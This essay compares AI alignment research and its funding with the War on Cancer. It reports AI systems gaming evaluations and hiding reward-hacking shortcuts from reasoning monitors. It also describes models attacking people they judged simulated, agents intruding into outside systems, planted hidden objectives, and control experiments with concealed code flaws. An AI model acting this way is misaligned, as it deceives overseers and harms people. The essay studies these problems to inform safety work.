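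Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Limited abilities will do less to keep the risk low as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This second complaint is more serious, because a method that might give the same result whether the risk is low or high cannot show whether a field is progressing.

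Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not show that the model was pretending, since a system could suspect a test in nearly every task, including real ones, and behave the same way throughout. But a system that behaved well whenever it suspected a test and badly otherwise would have passed at least 96% of these tests, so the score alone is not enough to tell which kind of system was tested.

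Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it, or have another AI system read it, for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this measure of alignment went wrong. A penalty for earning the reward without properly doing the task was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

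According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs are a fair count, shortcuts rose by 26% during training, and silent ones rose from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start. Anyone who judged the model by its words would have concluded that training had removed most of the problem. The run was small and did not feed into any product, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. Doctors who judged breast cancer transplants by tumour shrinkage also relied on a misleading sign, but the tumours really had shrunk, whereas training in Google's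 run changed what the model said while shortcuts became more common.

### Quick results, and when to trust them

The Google result also shows that alignment researchers are good at running controlled comparisons. In a comparable run, the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This makes it likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Doctors needed years to get an equally clear comparison for transplants in breast cancer.

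Less than three months after AISI reported the July incident, its researchers had rerun the exercise in simulated copies and published the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026). As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often concluded in its written reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

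In July the model behaved worse when it suspected that it was in a simulation, but the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the system seems to have thought that nobody could be hurt. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence, because a system may behave better in a test than in real use. The experiments are therefore better at finding faults than at showing that a system has none.

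The National Cancer Institute's mouse screen had a related weakness, because its quick results held only for leukaemias and lymphomas. Alignment researchers also need to know how far their results hold beyond the test, but failures outside it may be hard to notice or cause serious harm.

AI systems may be getting harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an AI system doing something undesirable, and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected. Alignment researchers therefore cannot assume that a system's written reasoning will remain as useful as it is now, whereas cancer researchers could generally count on having better instruments in the next decade.

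### Methods that newcomers can learn

Alignment has some routine practices, although it lacks theory. In early 2026 four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in one assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside their own organisations. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the exercise as a pilot. Newcomers also move from university clubs into short programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with experienced researchers, and some have results within months.

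John Wentworth, who made the "median researcher" argument about money, thinks this ease is the problem. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), he imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on how to make an AI system reveal what it knows, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue and a person judges them. He gets small but visible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. As this repeats, the field fills with people working on whatever gives results.

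Wentworth compares them to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He thinks some researchers also turn away from hard problems within seconds of meeting them. A third imaginary newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that nothing looks wrong. She sees no way to begin on the problem, goes back to easier work and justifies the choice afterwards. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing one.

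He assumes rather than shows that most alignment work is of the streetlight kind. He also admits that the selection he describes would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones. The cancer record is mixed on whether easy problems are the right ones. Doctors who went where results came quickly found cures for childhood leukaemia, but the same approach did much less for the common solid tumours.

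The history of biology also gives Wentworth some support. In the 1940s the physicist Max Delbrück gathered a small group that helped to found molecular biology, and James Watson trained in it. But these talented outsiders made progress on a deep problem partly by picking an easy case of it. They studied viruses that infect bacteria because the viruses were simple and gave results within a day.

### Is alignment pre-paradigmatic?

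Wentworth had hoped that alignment would stop being pre-paradigmatic and then progress much faster, but he now calls that hope "basically dead". One of Thomas Kuhn's examples of a pre-paradigmatic field, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), was the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century. Each school started from the effects its own theory explained best, and authors had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Benjamin Franklin's account of how a charged jar stores electricity then gave researchers a shared set of problems, so they could stop arguing about first principles and work on details.

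The description fits parts of alignment. Some researchers want to give AI systems good motives, others want to monitor systems whose motives they do not trust, and others want a mathematical theory of goals before anyone trusts experimental results. They disagree about whether a given result counts as progress, as Braun and Shlegeris did over the value of reverse-engineering neural networks.

Critics of the label reply that Kuhn's scheme rests largely on the cases in his own book, and that he was writing about sciences that aim at discovery. Alignment researchers instead want to build an AI system that does what people intend, so they agree more on the goal than on how to reach it. The critics also expect any theory of AI systems to look more like biology than physics, with many mechanisms and no short list of laws. Cancer research supports them on this point, because partial explanations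 such as the leukaemia enzyme were enough to produce good drugs even though the field never found an equivalent of Newton's laws.

On this view, alignment is closer to complex engineering and will advance as developers build systems, measure how they fail and correct them. Steam power is a better example than Apollo, which some who argue this way cite but which Spiegelman used in 1971 to make the opposite point. Engineers had been building steam engines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot, trying to explain their efficiency, laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824.

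Something similar happens in AI on a small scale. After the July incident, AISI stopped allowing internet access as standard in its hacking tests. But engineers can learn this way only if they notice the failures and can survive them. Boiler explosions killed many people, but each one was obvious and local. The sensor tampering that defeats Wentworth's Carol would hide the failure, and Google's training run has already produced a mild form of this problem.

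The argument over Kuhn therefore matters less than whether developers can reliably see when a system is misaligned. If they can, they may be able to improve it without a full theory, as leukaemia doctors did with their treatments. If they cannot, the comparison with engineering is much weaker. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He thinks Anthropic's approach looks good to anyone who believes alignment mainly needs care and competent operations, but that if the problems go well beyond that, the outlook is "rather grim for everyone".

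### Two differences from cancer

Alignment researchers can inspect and rerun the whole system they study, which doctors cannot do with a patient. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 481 million records of its models' work for signs of unauthorised access to outside computers, after a narrower search had missed one of four incidents. But an AI system, unlike a tumour, can recognise a test, so researchers can rerun a model as often as they like and still not learn how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

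## What do these cases suggest about funding alignment research now?

Funders of AI safety are increasing their spending in 2026 faster than Congress increased the cancer budget after 1971. Most of these funders are private donors, so a few dozen people now make the kind of funding decisions that Congress, the National Cancer Institute and its many reviewers shared in the 1970s.

### The money arriving in 2026

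The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

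The *AI safety funder bulletin* also lists ten smaller funders. Their funding and Coefficient Giving's add up to about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and the list counts some money twice because some of these funders give through one another. Only part of the money goes to alignment research.

| Funder and period | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
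| National Cancer Institute, 1971–1977 (in 2026 prices) | $1.9 billion | $4.4 billion | 2.3-fold in six years |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety work, 2024–2026 | $0.17 billion | Over $1 billion | About sixfold in two years |
| All funders in the bulletin, 2025–2026 | $0.55 billion | $1.8 billion | About threefold in one year |

AI safety funders will give about as much in 2026 as the National Cancer Institute had just before the War on Cancer, adjusted for inflation. But the institute could send its new money to established universities, while AI safety funders have to build much of their field as they fund it. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers. If they direct $1.8 billion a year, each handles an average of $30 million to $60 million. Robert Huebner of the cancer virus programme directed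 about $60 million in 1971, in today's money.

Coefficient Giving has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, it approved $10 million for him to start an institute that draws top mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent the debate method. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts the firm commitment at $108 million, with another $52 million depending on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The whole grant process took six weeks.

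Coefficient Giving has launched a public call for founders, which its *Project Tailwind* describes as a response to a shortage of talent. It pays a bounty for successful referrals and runs pitch days. The response to a British programme complicates that explanation. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round of its Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The programme has £27 million in total, so the average grant in this round was at most £450,000.

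Funders can be short of excellent founders while turning away many competent researchers, but they may also be short of people who can tell the two apart. Coefficient Giving says its staff time is the main limit on its impact.

Much larger sums may follow. Alexander Berger, the CEO of Coefficient Giving, projects about $40 billion a year in new giving from AI wealth (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). He assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, that this creates about $370 billion in charitable assets, and that donors spend a tenth of those assets each year. The $40 billion covers every cause, from global health to farm animal welfare. If AI safety received 5% of it, the field's annual funding would roughly double from its 2026 level.

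Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, reports that Anthropic had gone public by late November. Chen suspects that the main safety donors are heavily invested in AI, and asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies now depends on what investors think those companies are worth. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds.

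A crash could leave safety researchers without funding while they still needed it, because cheap competitors could ruin the leading companies while AI kept improving. One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much, since safety funding would be worth less if AI progress stalled, but that holds only if a crash slows progress.

### OpenAI's four-year programme

Alignment has already had one programme with a deadline. In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a four-year effort to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and then use large amounts of computing power to multiply its work.

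In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, meaning the chips that train and run AI systems, spread over four years. The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it didn't grow as the company bought more chips. If a company's compute doubles every six months, a fifth of what it had in 2023 is little more than 1% of its total two years later.

The team did produce research. In December 2023 it tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system, as people would have to do with superintelligence. It trained GPT-4 on answers from a GPT-2-level model. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, much better than its supervisor but worse than if it had been trained on correct answers.

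In May 2024, ten months into the programme, Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never come close to receiving its 20%.

Superalignment is weak evidence about whether its plan would have worked, because OpenAI never supplied the resources it had pledged. It is better evidence about who should control the funding. Congress voted on the cancer budget in public, and most of the increase remained after the 1976 deadline was missed. OpenAI controlled its own pledge, had commercial uses for the same chips, and published no accounts that would have let outsiders check whether it kept the pledge.

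Such accounts are still rare. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and doesn't assess it by individual workload. The company estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, based on rough labels for one week. It spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to uses other than paying customers. If all of that 73% was research, 6% of it would be about $240 million a quarter, or nearly $1 billion a year. One company's internal spending on safety may thus rival all of Coefficient Giving's, and the public has little to judge it by except one week of labels.

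### Science first, or money first?

Sol Spiegelman thought in 1971 that scientists should find the basic laws of cancer before mounting a large effort to cure it. John Wentworth takes a similar view of alignment, proposing a mostly separate community of people with the skills of physicists. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, an essay by an individual grantmaker, applies this view to particular grants. The grantmaker funds efforts to delay systems far beyond human ability, and funds technical work only if it is ambitious enough that it might apply to such systems.

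Imatinib, which chemists designed to block a known enzyme, best supports this reading. The strongest counterexample is childhood leukaemia, because thousands of children would have died if doctors had waited to understand the disease that well before treating it.

Building the science first also does not require spending less. The cancer institute paid for Howard Temin's work on the enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, but he chose the question. A funder who accepts Spiegelman's argument might spend heavily on alignment while leaving researchers free to abandon the funder's priorities.

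Craig Thompson of Memorial Sloan Kettering draws a different lesson from the same history, that money spent before the science exists can help create it. The virus programme's contract with Michael Bishop supports this, since it helped to reveal the first cancer gene in normal cells. But the enzyme that made his work possible came from research funded by ordinary grants before the Act.

Coefficient Giving has a more practical reason to spend now. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it thinks a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years, particularly if other donors will soon bring money that only experienced organisations could use well. The doubling of the NIH's budget shows a risk in this, since many of the people universities trained with the money finished only after the growth had stopped. Safety organisations that expand in expectation of new donations will face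 the same problem if they receive less than they expected.

Funders can partly protect themselves against this. The part of Resolution's grant that depends on hiring and compute gives Coefficient Giving a chance to stop, whereas the virus programme renewed its contracts almost automatically. Redwood's new funding of more than $70 million covers two years, which is long enough to recruit people but short for researchers who want to work on a problem that may give no results for five.

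### Tools, trial and error, and rival theories

The planners of the BRAIN Initiative funded instruments because they had no theory. None of the large AI safety funders has made funding tools its whole strategy, so the advice to do this for alignment is an inference from the brain programmes. The evidence for it is that a good tool can serve scientists who disagree about theory, as when both supporters and opponents of the virus theory of cancer used reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

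Excellent data did not explain the computer chip that Jonas and Kording studied or the worm whose wiring was mapped. Alignment researchers already have better access to their subject than neuroscientists do, so they have more to gain from a measure of success that a system cannot fool than from more data.

The history of cancer research supports funding ways to measure progress more strongly than it supports funding instruments. Doctors with no theory of leukaemia made progress because they could count the cancer cells in a child's blood. But funders tend to pay for whatever is easiest to measure. Coefficient Giving has renewed its support for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI's progress, with $68 million over three years, more than double its total for the previous four. Epoch's data help people see how fast AI is advancing but do little to show whether a system would behave well when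 it believed nobody was checking.

One way to build that kind of measure is to plant a fault in a model and see whether researchers can find it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, did not. The test's designers can score the results because they know the answer in advance, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

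Sidney Farber and Sarah Constantin would rely on trial and error, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, takes a similar position on part of alignment. In his reply to Braun, he wished that researchers studying the insides of networks had become pragmatic sooner, or been more careful in claiming progress towards ambitious goals. Redwood is best known for AI control, which means limiting the damage a system can do even if it is misaligned. In an early experiment, one team had a powerful model write programs and sometimes hide a flaw in them. Another team tried to catch the flaws with a weaker but trusted model and a little human checking. The researchers could count how many flaws got through, change the precautions and try again.

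Control experiments give researchers something close to the quick, clear feedback that leukaemia doctors had, but the attacking team can try only the attacks it thinks of. Quick results misled doctors about high-dose chemotherapy for breast cancer, and control experiments could mislead researchers too if a future system found an attack that no human team had imagined.

A funder who doesn't know which theory is right can also pay for several. In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and suggested about a hundred example projects. UK AISI's first 60 grants went to fields including economics, cognitive science and the mathematics of learning. One group at Yale and MIT will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check. Another at Stanford is testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might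 make it easier to predict what a system will learn. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced $7.5 million for the British programme, says the field needs more diversity as well as more speed.

The virus programme is the strongest argument for spreading alignment funding widely. It received most of the cancer institute's virology money in 1972, but the discovery behind the papillomavirus vaccine came from Germany. The checkpoint drugs also drew on French and Japanese research that American planners had not commissioned.

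Warren Weaver, who ran the natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation from 1932, is a counterexample. For some twenty years he put about four-fifths of his budget into molecular biology, a field so new that he had to name it. Most of the scientists who won Nobel Prizes for molecular biology by 1965 had received the foundation's money. His success was an exception, and people remember it more than the failures of funders who concentrated on the wrong field. Still, a hundred small grants might not have built the field, and the mouse brain atlas also needed a coordinated network of laboratories.

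AI safety may be less diversified than its range of topics suggests, because Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the money in the 2026 figures. A blind spot shared by its grantmakers would affect how most of the field's budget is spent.

### Can automated research make up for lost time?

Cancer research had fifty years after the National Cancer Act, and many of its best drugs arrived in the second half of that period. Resolution expects superintelligence may come within the next few years. If that is right, alignment researchers cannot wait for basic science to mature at its usual pace. Resolution proposes having AI do much of the work.

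It is betting on theory. Researchers who run experiments can keep improving a score without knowing whether it means anything. A mathematical proof is right or wrong, and a computer can check one written out in enough detail. Resolution argues that the best AI systems can now make real progress in theory, and the evidence from mathematics supports this. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the maintainers of a language for computer-checked proofs, certifies the result.

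Mathematicians can agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says without having a proof of it, but there is no agreed definition of what it means for a neural network to have safe goals. An AI system could therefore produce a correct proof based on a definition that leaves out the danger. Resolution plans to pair its theorists with people running small and medium-sized experiments, which should expose some bad definitions. It also says it may end up finding evidence of why alignment is hard, which would be useful if developers acted on it.

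AI has also quickly become better at experimental research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 chooses experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, and the same separate coding system ran all of them. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each problem. Efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

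The comparison depends on problems where progress can be scored, and scoring progress is where alignment is weakest. Choosing a good next experiment is also a different skill from noticing, as Temin did, that everyone is asking the wrong question. Even so, the result weakens the case for expecting alignment to take as long as cancer research did. Imatinib took 41 years partly because nobody could sequence genes at first and because tests in patients are slow, a delay that alignment research doesn't face.

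Unlike cancer researchers' laboratory equipment, AI systems used in this way may have misaligned goals, so people have to check their work. Proofs are relatively safe because a checker can reject a bad one regardless of who wrote it. Arguments about which definition to use, or how to interpret an experiment, can't be checked this way. This gives Resolution another reason to favour theory, but theory still needs researchers who can judge the definitions.

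### Committing money before the method is known

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of a related choice, how a company divides its compute among safety research, paying customers and capability research, which makes AI stronger. The model starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, describes both milestones. At full speed, the period between them lasts 18 months, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers.

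In the model, keeping a powerful system in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each step up in ability. Gan adds these two risks into a total hazard *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The main scenario assumes a 75% chance at full speed, which corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. Safety research builds up knowledge, and an amount *S* of knowledge multiplies all later risk by e^(−*S*), so knowledge is worth more the earlier it is gained.

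| Policy | Share of compute for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Larger constant share, taken from customers | 14.8% | 58% |
| Early safety research, taken from customers | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |

The last two policies reduce customers' service by the same amount, about 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months. Moving the safety work earlier cuts the total hazard to about 0.71, roughly half its original level. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the early policy lowers it to 14%.

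Gan then asked what happens if a regulator must fix the shares before anyone knows how safety research works. The exercise covers 13 possible worlds. In some, safety research is less productive, or lessons from one system carry over poorly to stronger ones. In ten of the 13, safety work does not also make AI more capable. In those ten, a regulator who chose one fixed rule for all 13 would do almost as well as one who knew which world was real, with a chance of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher. Not knowing makes little difference because the rule causes the same lost service and delay however safety research turns out to work.

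The answer changes if safety work also speeds up capability research. The rule then causes less delay and customers lose less than expected, so a regulator who had known this would have put the savings into more safety research. At the same service budget, the worst shortfall in this case was about five to six percentage points, depending on whether customers could use the compute that capability research frees at the end.

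This is the closest thing to a formal argument for funding alignment before it has an established science, but it supports less than it seems to. Gan's rule can be nearly as good as any alternative and still fail. If the danger continues after the 18 months, the rule leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe in one version of the scenario. The model also assumes that safety research works at some rate, so it does not address Watson's and Wentworth's concern that extra money would buy little or no real knowledge. Gan set that rate to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a twelve-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

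The exception for work that advances capability may apply to most alignment research. Training on human ratings began partly as alignment research and then made chatbots commercially successful. An automated alignment researcher, like the one Superalignment planned, would probably be good at other AI research too. Resolution does no large training runs, which should limit how much its work speeds up AI, and its focus on theory probably limits this too.

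### Buying time as a form of prevention

The decline in smoking prevented more cancer deaths than better treatment did, and it didn't depend on anyone knowing how smoke damages genes. The nearest counterpart in AI is slower development, which could reduce the danger even if researchers still lack a theory of alignment.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a version of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Gan, Amodei wants to use the time gained for safety research.

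Unlike quitting smoking, which removes a cause of cancer, a company's 90-day wait only postpones a danger, so it is only as useful as the research people do during it. Three such waits would add about nine months to Gan's 18-month period. That could matter if AI systems do much of the research, but it is far shorter than the decades that cancer biology needed.

A delay can also add risk. Companies keep installing chips while they wait, so, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out, a company that pauses reaches each later level of ability with more compute. It can use the extra compute for safety, but it could also advance faster once the pause ends. Systems already in use also pose a risk during the pause. In Gan's model this risk is small near the start of the period and grows with ability, so an early delay adds less of it than a late one.

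Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford evaluators and safety assessments more easily than a small one. But Amodei's interest in the rules does not settle whether they would reduce the danger. Tobacco restrictions worked even though tobacco companies had the opposite interest and fought them for decades.

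Rivalry is a harder objection. The writer Scott Alexander argues against asking worried employees to leave AI companies and raise the alarm. He wants to keep open the option for the more careful companies to move as fast as they can, gain a lead, and use it to make their systems safe before release. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) replies that this is functionally the same plan as a race for national dominance, because in both cases people who see themselves as the good side speed up the technology they fear.

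A lead gives a company time only if the company stops to use it, and Superalignment shows how commercial priorities can displace a company's own safety plans. But a careful company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Gan's model accounts for this by limiting any delay to twelve months, which represents the risk that a competitor could overtake.

Each person who quit smoking became safer whether or not anyone else quit. An AI company that slows down reduces the risk from its own systems, but everyone remains exposed to the systems its rivals build. Companies and governments would therefore have to agree on limits and check that others kept to them. Even though each smoker could act alone, American deaths from lung cancer did not begin to fall until some forty years after researchers identified the cause.
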